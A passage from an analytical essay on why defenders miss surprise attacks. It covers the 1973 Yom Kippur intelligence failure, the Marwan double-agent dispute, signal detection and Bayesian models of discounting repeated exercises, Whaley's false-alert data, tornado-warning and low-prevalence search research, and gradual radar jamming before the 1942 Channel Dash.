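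Nearly all the specialists expected war, although they had watched every exercise and repetition should have dulled them most. Zusia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk, took Hussein's warning seriously, and Shalev had dismissed him as an alarmist. The heads of the directorate, who had publicly committed themselves to the Concept and had a success in May to defend, remained calm. In the review of 5 October, they gave the balance of forces as their reason, not the number of exercises that had ended quietly.

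Foreign intelligence services make a useful comparison, because they had no reservists to call up. The Israeli historian Avi Shlaim once expressed the perception of a threat as a product:

*perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

If either intention or capability is close to zero, so is the threat. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, uses this to argue that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well. They saw that a limited victory would serve him and that he would have to fight if diplomacy failed. According to CIA (2012), the agency had credible reports in May 1973 that Sadat was not bluffing. The analysts went wrong by assuming that the Egyptian army was not capable of carrying out his intentions.

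The comparison is imperfect. Ray Cline, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, said afterwards that the Israelis had brainwashed first themselves and then the Americans. Still, the comparison suggests that a low opinion of Egyptian capability could produce the same mistake even where routine played little part. In Israel that low opinion was hardly separate from the Concept, which inferred what Egypt intended from what Israelis thought it could do. Tovy faults Israeli officers for studying capabilities and neglecting intentions, but they had also misjudged the relevant capability, since Egypt could hold a narrow strip of Sinai even though it could not conquer the whole peninsula.

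The exercise still mattered because it gave people who already thought war unlikely a single ordinary explanation for the troops, the ammunition and the bridges. The spring alert had given their opinion more authority. But without the Concept, an exercise in Egypt probably could not have reassured anyone about 850 Syrian tanks.

### Dissent and the cost of mobilizing

The analysts' fears never reached the cabinet, partly because of how Israel organized its intelligence. Only the military directorate was allowed to produce assessments. The Mossad collected information but had no authority to challenge the estimate, and nobody invited Zamir to the meeting on 3 October. Divided analysts in Washington in 1968 had settled on wording everyone could accept, whereas in Israel only the senior officers' view went out, with no mention of the disagreement.

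Most of the specialists in the responsible office expected war a day before the attack, which may be the most damaging fact in the case. It is less certain that passing on their judgment would have changed the outcome. Meir had been uneasy enough on 3 October to need calming, so she might well have acted on it. Dayan is harder to judge, because he thought little of Arab armies and held back from full mobilization on the morning of 6 October even after a warning that war would come that day.

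His hesitation is the best evidence that the burden of mobilizing mattered by itself, because by then he no longer needed an exercise as a reason to wait. A country whose army consists mostly of reservists cannot call them up at every alarm, and Brookings describes Israeli officers as determined not to "cry wolf every time the skies darkened". The record does not show how much the expense of the spring alert, rather than its outcome, influenced them in October. At the meeting on 3 October, Shalev cited his directorate's accuracy, and the accounts do not record him mentioning money.

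### Whose agent was Marwan?

Another explanation is that Egypt planted the Concept through Marwan. In September 2025 the Israeli newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* published an investigation by the journalist Ronen Bergman, based on unpublished intelligence files, which concluded that Marwan had worked for Egypt throughout. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report reignites espionage* summarizes the findings. From late August 1973, Marwan took part in meetings at which Sadat and Assad chose 6 October. He then gave the Mossad other dates, along with assessments that there would be no war. Shlomo Gazit, who took over military intelligence after the war, had called him the central cog in the deception, in remarks made public only after Gazit's death. The Mossad called Bergman's findings baseless.

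The ICGS article makes a similar case. It says Marwan reported in mid-September that the attack would come at the end of the year, then was silent until the night of 4 October. It also accuses him of never reporting that Egypt had cut back its war aims in 1972.

The accounts conflict on that last point, as the ICGS account acknowledges. According to Brookings, Marwan told the Mossad after April 1973 that Sadat now considered the missiles sufficient cover for a crossing and a short advance. If so, the directorate kept its assumption even after Marwan, the source of much of it, had withdrawn it, and he can hardly take the main blame.

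The date is in dispute too. In the Brookings account, Egyptian and Syrian officers agreed only on early October when they met in August, at a meeting of about a dozen people, and the two governments did not choose the exact day until 3 October. If so, Marwan could not have passed on the exact date in August, though "the end of the year" was still badly wrong. His error about the hour on 6 October is easier to excuse, because Egyptian plans had long assumed an attack at six in the evening and Egypt moved it to two o'clock only in the final talks with Syria. The changing dates he gave over the previous year are not especially suspicious either, given the range of dates that Mubarak had proposed to Egyptian commanders.

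Most Egyptians regard Marwan as a national hero who fooled Israel. Mohamed Rashad, a former deputy head of Egyptian intelligence, disagreed in a television interview in December 2026. *Former Deputy Intelligence Chief* (Dalia al-Zanini, 2026), an article on the Egyptian news site Masrawy, reports that he cited Zamir's cable to Meir, which is now public and records Marwan's warning. Rashad said that Israel began mobilizing because of the warning and that the troops it called up joined the counter-attack on the Egyptians at the canal. He concluded that the information was true and that there had been no deception.

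This carries some weight because it comes from an Egyptian intelligence officer, but the cable proves only what Marwan said, not whom he was working for. The ICGS paper argues that the warning came too late to stop the crossing but early enough to save Marwan's reputation as a spy. That is possible, but it would have been a strange risk for Egypt to take, because every hour of warning threatened an operation that depended on surprise. *A Question of Loyalty*, a journal article on the dispute, finds the arguments that he was a double agent groundless, and Brookings also judges that he was genuinely working for Israel. That remains the better-supported view, although Bergman's files have made Marwan's silence in September harder to explain.

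He warned of war repeatedly from 1972 onward and no war came. The directorate would have learned to doubt such warnings whether he was honest or not, so his loyalty matters less here than it might seem.

### Skilled or primitive?

Writers still disagree about how good the Egyptian deception was. Mansour calls it a work of genius, and Tovy thinks it worked perfectly. Rezk finds it odd that Egyptians, in their accounts, praise the plan's ingenuity but also say they were surprised that Israel failed to grasp what the last preparations meant. They would have had less reason for surprise if they had been confident that their cover was convincing.

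Tovy points out that the basic method was not new, since Moscow had used it against Czechoslovakia only five years earlier. The cover also did not explain Syria's tanks or the Soviet families, and it failed to convince most of the specialists who looked at it closely.

Egypt's planners were much better at keeping the secret and at choosing whom to persuade. They had read what Israel's leaders said about them and reinforced those views. A clumsier plan might also have worked, given how firmly Zeira held his view. But Egypt could not count on that, and its crossing would have been in serious danger if Israel had called up its reserves even two days earlier.

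## When ignoring a familiar exercise is reasonable

A defender who has watched twenty exercises end without an attack may be acting reasonably by not responding to the twenty-first. Inaction can result from habituation, but also from a sound estimate that the risk has fallen or from the burden of an alert.

A habituated watch officer would respond less even if this year's exercise looked different. *Rational discounting*, by contrast, means lowering the estimated chance of attack only as much as past exercises without an attack justify. A government may also judge the danger correctly but not mobilize, because it cannot afford to call up its army every autumn.

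New evidence helps to distinguish rational discounting from habituation. If ammunition arrives in quantities that no earlier exercise needed, a defender who has been discounting rationally should become worried again, while a habituated one may not. A government that is holding back because of cost will still rate the risk as high if asked for an estimate. Historical cases seldom allow such a clear test, though Dayan's hesitation on the morning of 6 October 1973 comes close.

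### Seeing less or demanding more

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the problem of spotting aircraft by radar, separates two ways a warning system can miss attacks. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposes using it to score intelligence analysts. An analyst who raises the alarm before an attack scores a hit, and one who stays quiet scores a miss. When no attack is coming, an alarm is false and silence is correct. Because evidence varies in strength, the analyst needs a threshold for how strong it must be before raising the alarm.

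The ability to tell attacks from harmless activity is a separate matter from the threshold. The usual measure is

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning staff raises the alarm before 84 per cent of attacks and during 16 per cent of harmless exercises. Its *d′*, which measures how well it tells attacks from exercises, is 2. Some years later it raises the alarm before only half of attacks. If its false-alarm rate has dropped to 2.3 per cent, *d′* is still 2 and the staff now wants stronger evidence before raising the alarm. If the false-alarm rate is still 16 per cent, *d′* has fallen to 1 and the staff has become worse at telling attacks from exercises. An inquiry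 that counted only missed attacks could not distinguish these cases. Lowering the threshold for an alarm would restore the original performance only in the first case.

A higher threshold can be reasonable. It should rise when attacks seem less likely or when false alarms have worse consequences. Habituation may appear as a threshold that is too high, or as a lower *d′* if bored staff stop looking at the details. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are therefore not enough to show that a defender has become habituated. An analyst also has to work out what threshold the risk of attack and the consequences of errors would have justified.

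Thresholds also move after a public failure. McClelland's example is the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile in May 1987 and lost 37 men to its missiles. In July 1988 another American warship in the Gulf, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made captains readier to fire. That is plausible, but the crew of the *Vincennes* also mistook an airliner for a fighter, which is a failure to tell the two apart. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer 1981) reports a similar shift in Israel. When Anwar Sadat announced in 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that the visit was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

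More suspicion is not the same as better judgment. Heuer cites ten cases, collected by Barton Whaley, in which one side's detailed attack plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. Ten cases from a study of surprise and deception prove little about analysts in general, but in these cases changing the threshold for believing a warning would not have helped, because the recipients found the fake plans more convincing than the genuine ones.

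Even very good analysts will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. McClelland shows this with a drug test that catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-users. In a company of 1,000 people, 20 of whom use drugs, the test flags 19 users and 49 innocent employees, so a positive result is right only 28 per cent of the time. A government that wants most of its warnings to come true would need a far more accurate test than this one, or would have to issue fewer warnings.

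### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A neighbour holds a large exercise every autumn. Before the first one, the defender puts the chance that it covers an attack at 10 per cent. After *n* exercises have ended quietly, the estimate for the next is

*chance of attack = 1 / (10 + n)*

The rule treats the defender's initial estimate as if it were based on ten earlier exercises, one of which was cover for an attack. Each later exercise that passes without an attack adds one harmless case to the count.

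The defender loses 1 unit by mobilizing, whether or not an attack comes. If an attack does come, being ready prevents a loss of 20 units. Mobilizing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. After ten quiet exercises, the defender's estimate of that chance is exactly 5 per cent, so mobilizing and not mobilizing are equally good. After the eleventh, the estimate is 4.8 per cent, and the defender stops mobilizing. After twenty, it is 3.3 per cent.

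Suppose the neighbour now calls up reservists for the twenty-first exercise, and that a call-up is three times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary exercise. Before the call-up, the chance of an attack was 3.3 per cent, or odds of 1 to 29. The call-up triples the odds to 3 to 29, which is a chance of 3 in 32, or 9.4 per cent, high enough to make mobilizing worthwhile again.

But if the neighbour has called up reservists for every exercise, the ratio falls to 1, much as it did for the trains that reached the border every September, so the estimate stays at 3.3 per cent.

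| Situation | Chance of attack | Expected saving from mobilizing (cost: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first exercise | 10% | 2.0 |
| After 10 quiet exercises | 5% | 1.0 |
| After 11 | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| After 20 | 3.3% | 0.67 |
| After 20, with a call-up that is rare in exercises | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| After 20, with a call-up that happens in every exercise | 3.3% | 0.67 |

The quiet endings lowered this defender's estimate from 10 to 3.3 per cent, and the routine call-ups removed the evidence that would have raised it again. The second effect of this conditioning is much more valuable to an attacker. If call-ups had stayed rare in exercises, it would have taken 48 quiet autumns for a call-up to stop being a good enough reason to mobilize.

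Exercises that end without an attack raise the defender's threshold for evidence. Before the first exercise, the defender should mobilize unless the evidence is fairly reassuring. After twenty, it should wait for evidence at least one and a half times as likely before an attack as in an exercise. Routine call-ups instead make attacks and exercises look more alike, which reduces *d′*, the defender's ability to tell them apart. Even with correct reasoning and full attention, the defender will not have mobilized if the twenty-first exercise is cover for an attack.

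These results depend heavily on how confident the defender was in its initial estimate. If the 10 per cent had rested on 100 earlier exercises, ten of which had covered attacks, then twenty more quiet ones would lower it only to 8.3 per cent, and mobilizing would still be worthwhile. The stakes matter as much, since a small country whose survival is at risk might estimate that readiness saves 200 rather than 20. Its threshold would then be 0.5 per cent, and it should keep mobilizing through about 190 quiet exercises. Two governments can therefore watch the same exercises, start from the same estimate, make no errors and still act differently.

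The example also leaves out the choice officials make most often, which is to wait for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* includes that choice in its formal model of an analyst's decision to warn, which it applies to Pearl Harbor. Whether waiting is sensible depends partly on how long the response takes. Officials who need two days to assemble an army of reservists have to decide on weaker evidence than officials whose army is already in its trenches.

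### Why past exercises may be a poor sample

The neighbour chooses which exercise will cover an attack, but the formula counts every past exercise equally, as if chance made that choice. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use a resource that makes surprise possible but that it may lose by using, such as a double agent, a broken code or a sudden change in a standard procedure. An exercise that always ends with the troops going home is a standard procedure, and an attacker can depart from it once with great effect.

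Axelrod proved that the best policy in a model of this type is a threshold rule, under which the owner keeps the resource in reserve until the stakes reach a certain level and then uses it. The proof does not extend to some more complicated models. He illustrated the rule with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes. On average, a player who uses the resource on any roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or higher makes $8.25, the best possible result, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

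These results apply to a game in which a player who holds back the resource pays the number rolled, in dollars, and a player who uses it wins double the number and stops. A player who waits for at least a three wins $9 on average and loses an average of 75 cents first. A player who waits for a six wins $12 but loses an average of $15 first, so waiting for a higher roll helps only up to a point.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later restated the model for attacks on computer networks. In their version the value of a resource is

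*V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]*

Here *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the owner's threshold on a given occasion, and *G* is the average gain when they do. *P* is the chance that the resource survives to the next occasion if the owner leaves it alone, and *S* is the chance that it survives being used. The discount *w* is included because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now. The owner picks the threshold that makes *V* largest. The owner has more reason to wait when the resource is likely to last if unused, when it seldom survives use, and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

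Exercise cover seems to meet all three conditions. It lasts if unused, since another year without an attack doesn't weaken the innocent explanation and may strengthen it. Once an army has used an exercise to invade, its neighbours are unlikely to believe the next announcement. Wars are also rare, and their stakes are very high. Suppose that unused cover always lasts until the next year, that used cover survives one time in ten, and that *w* is 0.9. If the stakes equal the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, the best policy is to wait for a five or a six, though waiting for a four or higher is almost as good. If the stakes double with each number on the die, from 1 to 32, the attacker should wait for a six.

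Quiet exercises in calm years are almost no guide to what a neighbour will do in a crisis if it is saving its cover for one. Suppose the defender has seen twenty quiet exercises, all in calm years, and the next falls in a crisis. If the neighbour has been saving its cover, all twenty were certain to be quiet, and the defender should still put the chance of attack in the crisis at the original 10 per cent. If the exercises were a fair sample, a run of twenty quiet ones had only a 31 per cent chance of happening, and the estimate should fall to 3.3 per cent. A defender who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now favour the first by about three to one, and should put the chance of attack at 8.4 per cent.

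A neighbour with no intention of attacking would also have gone twenty years without doing so. If the defender gives that possibility the same initial weight as the other two, the estimate drops to 4.8 per cent, just below the point at which mobilizing is worthwhile. Axelrod's argument therefore shows only that a record of exercises without an attack cannot establish whether a familiar exercise is dangerous. The defender has to rely on what it knows about the neighbour's aims and how much is at stake this year.

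His model also treats the stakes as random and outside the control of the resource's owner. A government planning a war partly creates its own stakes, and may want the war for reasons unrelated to how well its cover still works. Saving the cover for a major occasion is also not always the best choice in the model. If the cover is likely to become less effective over time and important occasions are far apart, it may be better to use it in peacetime for something smaller, such as misleading the other side about which weapons to buy.

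It is reasonable for a defender to discount exercises in calm years and start the count afresh in a crisis, provided it can recognize the crisis. To do so, it has to judge how the attacker sees the stakes. In August 1968 the dispute over Czechoslovakia seemed to Washington to be dying down. Axelrod expected leaders to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and a defender who has correctly predicted twenty harmless exercises is prone to that mistake. He also thought that better observation might increase the scope for surprise. One reason might be that a defender who sees more of its neighbour's routine trusts it more.

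Governments can sometimes use agreements to remove opportunities for surprise. Axelrod noted that a treaty can divide a withdrawal or arms reduction into stages of roughly equal importance, so that breaking the treaty never offers either side an unusually large gain.

### The cost of never standing down

In the worked example, a defender who treats every exercise as an attack spends 20 units mobilizing for twenty exercises, as much as readiness saves in one attack. Mobilizing could do more harm in practice, since it may alarm the neighbour and start the war it was meant to guard against.

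An attacker can also raise the defender's costs on purpose by causing false alarms. Heuer points out that a watch office, whose staff look for signs of attack all day, is very hard to persuade that nothing is happening but easier to provoke into an alert. An opponent could trigger several alerts with no attack planned, so that the next one meets with more scepticism. This adds little expense for an army that would be training anyway, but each time the defender pays for a mobilization and trusts its own warnings a little less.

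Some writers on surprise attack nevertheless want defenders to act sooner. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) describes American officers who argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an unmistakable sign of war and ended further apart than they began. Copple concludes that military plans should not depend on such a sign. The commanders at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning ten days before the 1941 attack and were waiting for something clearer. When radar picked up the approaching Japanese aircraft, the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland.

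The worked example partly supports Copple. Waiting for certainty means mobilizing only when the probability of attack is near 100 per cent, which would make sense only if a false alarm did nearly as much harm as readiness prevents in a real attack. The defender who mobilized at 9.4 per cent was right to do so, although no attack would follow about nine times out of ten.

But Copple's two main cases, Pearl Harbor and the war of 1973, both ended in an attack. Heuer raised the same objection to an earlier study by Abraham Ben-Zvi, which examined five surprise attacks and concluded that governments should give more weight to signs of military preparation and less to their assumptions about enemy strategy. Heuer thought this might well be sound advice, but he noted that Ben-Zvi had left out the cases in which analysts saw alarming signs and correctly dismissed them as manoeuvres or bluff. Historians'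 collections of surprise attacks make tolerance look foolish because they leave out such cases, much as a defender's memory of quiet exercises makes it look safe because it includes no attacks.

Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that many sources of intelligence failure are dilemmas rather than faults that reform could cure. Choosing the threshold for treating an exercise as a possible attack is a clear example. A lower threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, unless the defender also gets better at telling exercises from attack preparations. Axelrod, responding to the idea that nothing deserves trust once the stakes are high enough, said that "something has to be trusted".

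A defender can take limited precautions instead of choosing between mobilizing and doing nothing. Suppose that cancelling leave and moving ammunition forward means a loss of 0.2 units but prevents a loss of 10 if an attack comes. These measures are worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 2 per cent, so a defender who rightly stopped mobilizing after eleven quiet exercises should keep taking them until about the fortieth. The measures would leave the defender only half ready, with its reservists still at home.

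## Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

If false alarms weaken a defender's response, attackers should achieve surprise more often after them. Whaley's data on 163 military operations between 1914 and 1968 allow a rough test. He recorded whether there had been earlier false alerts, his term for false alarms, and whether the attacker achieved surprise. Attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations that followed false alerts (85 per cent) and in 85 of the other 143 (59 per cent).

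Excluding the most extreme cases, attackers who achieved surprise inflicted about five casualties for each one they suffered, compared with about one for each without surprise.

Whaley also thought that the risk of surprise grew with the number of false alerts. But attackers achieved surprise in 8 of 10 operations after a single false alert and in 9 of 10 after two or more, so this trend depends on a difference of one operation.

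### False alerts and deception together

The 1980 CIA research paper *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* repeated the comparison with a version of Whaley's data that ran to 1973. Surprise followed in 92 per cent of the cases with earlier false alerts and in 67 per cent of those without. But deception also produces surprise, so false alerts could look effective merely because they tended to occur in battles where the attacker was deceiving the defender anyway. Separating the battles with deception from those without it gives a fairer comparison.

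| Battles | Surprise after false alerts | Surprise without false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |
| Attacker used deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| No deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |

Accounting for deception removes most of the apparent effect of false alerts, shrinking the gap in how often surprise occurred from about 26 percentage points to 7. Attackers used deception in 88 per cent of the battles with false alerts but in only 58 per cent of the others. From that difference alone, one would expect surprise in about 22 of the 26 battles with false alerts, and it occurred in 24.

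Even the remaining 7 points could be due to chance. Attackers who used deception failed to achieve surprise in only nine battles, none of which followed a false alert. If false alerts had no effect, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that none of the nine followed one.

These figures don't show that false alerts are harmless. Even without false alerts, deception was followed by surprise 92 per cent of the time, so adding them could not have raised the rate much. Only three battles had false alerts without deception, far too few to measure the effect of false alerts alone.

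The comparison would also be misleading if attackers had caused the false alerts as part of their deception, because holding deception constant would then remove some of the effect being measured. But the 1980 paper found that attackers rarely planned the false alerts, and Whaley's earlier data suggest that some came from postponed attacks. Of 162 operations with a planned date, the attacker postponed 71 at least once, usually because of bad weather or poor administration. In at least 5 of Whaley's 17 cases of surprise after false alerts, some of the warnings had been accurate, but the attacker had postponed the operation. Three of those five were the German invasions of the Netherlands, Belgium and France, which all began on 10 May 1940, so the same postponements count three times.

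It is less clear why unplanned false alerts and deception occurred together so often. The size of the operation may explain it. A large attack gives the attacker more reason to deceive, and it takes longer to prepare, so the plan has more time to leak and the date more time to slip. Postponement by itself was associated with only slightly more surprise. Attackers achieved surprise in 65 per cent of the operations they postponed and 58 per cent of those that Whaley counted as on schedule.

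### How Whaley chose and coded the battles

Whaley tried to list every case of strategic surprise or deception in the wars he studied, but he included only selected examples of smaller surprises and of operations with neither surprise nor deception. He warned that this last group was grossly under-represented. Because the battles are a convenience sample, the 67 per cent in the table is not the rate at which attackers in general achieve surprise.

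He also worked from histories written by people who knew how each battle had ended. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explained that whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. Such a search would probably find more deception in surprise attacks than in other attacks, even if it was equally common in both. According to the summary of his early results printed with Davis and Grabo's talk, deception was a main cause or significant factor in 82 per cent of strategic surprises, but that figure may partly reflect his closer search of those cases.

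The same problem probably affects the data on false alerts. When a military disaster follows an ignored warning, historians write about the earlier false alarms that led people to ignore it. They have less reason to mention a false alarm before a successful defence. Coding cases in hindsight could therefore exaggerate both the effect of false alerts and the role of the deception that seems to explain that effect.

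### Cancelled shocks and tornado warnings

In an experiment, the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with a shock again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. Breznitz called this the false alarm effect and later studied it in more complicated situations.

The volunteers' weaker fear could be habituation, or they could have been reasonably discounting the warning, since someone who has seen an experimenter call off one shock has grounds to expect the next to be called off too. Weaker fear also may not lead to less action, because a calm person can still go down to the cellar when the siren sounds.

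Tornado warnings offer evidence of how false alarms affect what people do. About 75 per cent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, they found more deaths and injuries where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

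Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had responded less, but later surveys have produced conflicting evidence. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim and colleagues, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. It found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took shelter, and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. Other researchers have found that the actual ratio does predict how people respond.

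Both groups found that residents' beliefs about false alarms had little to do with the real rate in their county. Few people can therefore be deliberately calculating how much to discount warnings, although they might still learn from experience without being able to state the rate. The casualty study counts deaths rather than relying on what people say they did, but it is weaker on the cause, because areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics missed. It is plausible that false alarms increase tornado deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

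In laboratory work with automatic alarms, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered when no more than half were valid. They did this much less when they could check whether an alarm was valid, though how busy they were with other tasks also mattered. By analogy, officials may be less inclined to dismiss a warning if they can see the evidence for it.

### Missing what is rare

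A defender can also miss a sign of attack without any earlier false alarms. People searching for an object find it less reliably when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites work showing the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it in drivers, who become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

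The effect can be severe for a rare kind of target even when targets in general are less rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted those 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because any of many signs could reveal an attack, and they have never seen most of them.

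*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes two experiments that compared threatening targets with harmless ones, including cockroaches and caterpillars. People missed rare targets more often than common ones whether or not the targets were threatening.

Researchers long attributed these misses mainly to a shift in the threshold for reporting a target and a tendency to stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation closer to habituation. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses of the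 final data from 60 people, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups.

If that result holds up, a bored watch officer misses warnings partly because he has stopped looking, and telling him to report weaker evidence won't help much. However, Dewis and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had been paying attention to, and looking for a T on a home computer is duller than most intelligence work.

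The remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, which was to add short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which suggests that they had at least partly lowered the threshold for reporting a target. In the breast-screening study, adding test images with known cancers was no better at catching cancer than having two people read each scan.

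### When rare threats seem more common

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocuous ones unethical. Warning participants about the effect didn't prevent it, and neither did paying them to resist it.

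On this evidence, a long peace might lead analysts to treat minor troop movements as alarming, whereas the studies of rare targets suggest that they would overlook major ones. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. People looked for a T among Ls, with the T present in 80 per cent of displays in some blocks and 20 per cent in others. The 106 people who were told after each search whether they had been right missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received no feedback missed about as many rare targets as common ones but reported more that were not there.

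Cox suggests that feedback makes people confident that targets are rare, so they demand more evidence before reporting one. Without feedback, they may suspect that they are missing targets and so demand less evidence.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Dewis and colleagues gave none after each search, yet their participants still missed more of the rare targets. Their target was rarer than Cox's, and its frequency stayed constant for each participant, whereas it changed for Cox's participants. Either difference might matter. Age seems to matter too. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older people widened their categories less than younger people did, possibly because they were more inclined to repeat their earlier answers.

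### Intelligence staffs and an opponent who adapts

The studies of rare targets probably apply best to people who scan satellite photographs or intercepted messages for hours, since their work resembles baggage screening. They apply less well to an analyst who has weeks to study a build-up and can return to an earlier judgment. In the laboratory, some misses happen because people answer "no target" too quickly, and they catch many of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer. Israel also did not overlook the signs before its failure in October 1973.

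Intelligence analysts also get feedback on some judgments but not others. When an exercise ends and the troops go home, the analysts learn that it did not cover an attack. They may never learn the answers to smaller questions, such as whether a particular train carried real ammunition. If Cox is right about feedback, they could become slower to predict war while treating more and more minor events as suspicious. Nobody has tested this on a warning staff, but if it happens, a steady flow of small warnings does not show that the staff is still alert to a large attack.

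Real attacks are also too rare to give analysts much practice. Davis and Grabo complained in 1972 that US analysts had little chance to learn on the job. Apart from Southeast Asia and some conflicts they considered minor, they listed only three important warning problems since 1967: the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet-Chinese border crisis of 1969. Few analysts would have worked on more than one. A staff could simulate the bursts of frequent targets that helped in the laboratory, but it should expect this to cause more false alarms.

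The largest difference is that an attacker can choose when to act. A tornado is no more likely to hit a town because its residents ignored the last siren, but an army can wait until its neighbour has stopped responding to alarms. Suppose a warning staff misses 10 per cent of attacks when it is alert and 30 per cent after a long run of exercises that led to no attack (these figures are invented). If attacks came equally often in both conditions, the staff would miss 20 per cent. If the opponent always waited until after such a run, it would miss 30 per cent. An experiment that presents its targets at random will therefore understate the danger from an opponent who can tell when the defender's attention has slipped.

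Attackers often can't tell whether false alarms have weakened a defender's response. They may see whether a neighbour calls up its reserves, but not whether its analysts are bored or its leaders have privately become more worried. The 1980 finding that attackers rarely planned false alerts suggests that few tried to cause this kind of fatigue deliberately, though such plans might have left little trace in the histories Whaley used. An attacker can still benefit from fatigue it did not plan, as Germany probably did after its postponements in 1940.

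None of the experiments tested how a false alarm affects people's reputations inside a government. If those who raised the alarm lose credibility, as they did in Israel in the spring of 1973, officials could take the next warning less seriously even if every analyst still pays full attention.

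## Gradual change that resets what counts as normal: Russia before February 2022

A neighbour that trains every autumn and then sends everyone home gives a defender a fixed level to compare with. But if the neighbour's forces are slightly larger after each exercise and the defender accepts each new level as normal, the next increase looks small as well. This is a *moving baseline*. The defender resets it after each small increase, so a large total change never stands out.

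Suppose a neighbour's forces at the border grow by 10 per cent a month, and the defender raises the alarm when those forces are 25 per cent above a baseline. If the baseline is always last month's figure, the alarm never sounds, although the force triples within a year. If the baseline stays at the starting level, the alarm sounds in the third month. Analysts who miss the growth may be alert, so this mistake differs from habituation. But a fixed baseline can cause false alarms. If the neighbour adds a permanent, harmless garrison that raises its forces by 30 per cent, the alarm will sound every month from then on.

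### Jamming before the escape from Brest, 1942

In February 1942 Germany wanted to bring three warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, home from Brest, on France's Atlantic coast. The shortest route ran through the English Channel, past British coastal radar. Jamming could blind the radar, but a sudden burst of it would have warned the British. According to *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study of the escape by the RAF officer Byford, General Martini, who ran the German air force's communications, gradually made the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks. British watch officers who found the noise suspicious got a reputation as "scaremongers".

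Accounts of the jamming differ. RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) also describes a slow increase from early February, while in the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* the increase lasts only three days. According to the US Army's deception manual, *FM 90-2*, the Germans jammed the radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. Through ordinary conditioning, operators would have learned to ignore a burst that never changed. Their baseline would have moved only if the noise level rose, as it does in most of these accounts.

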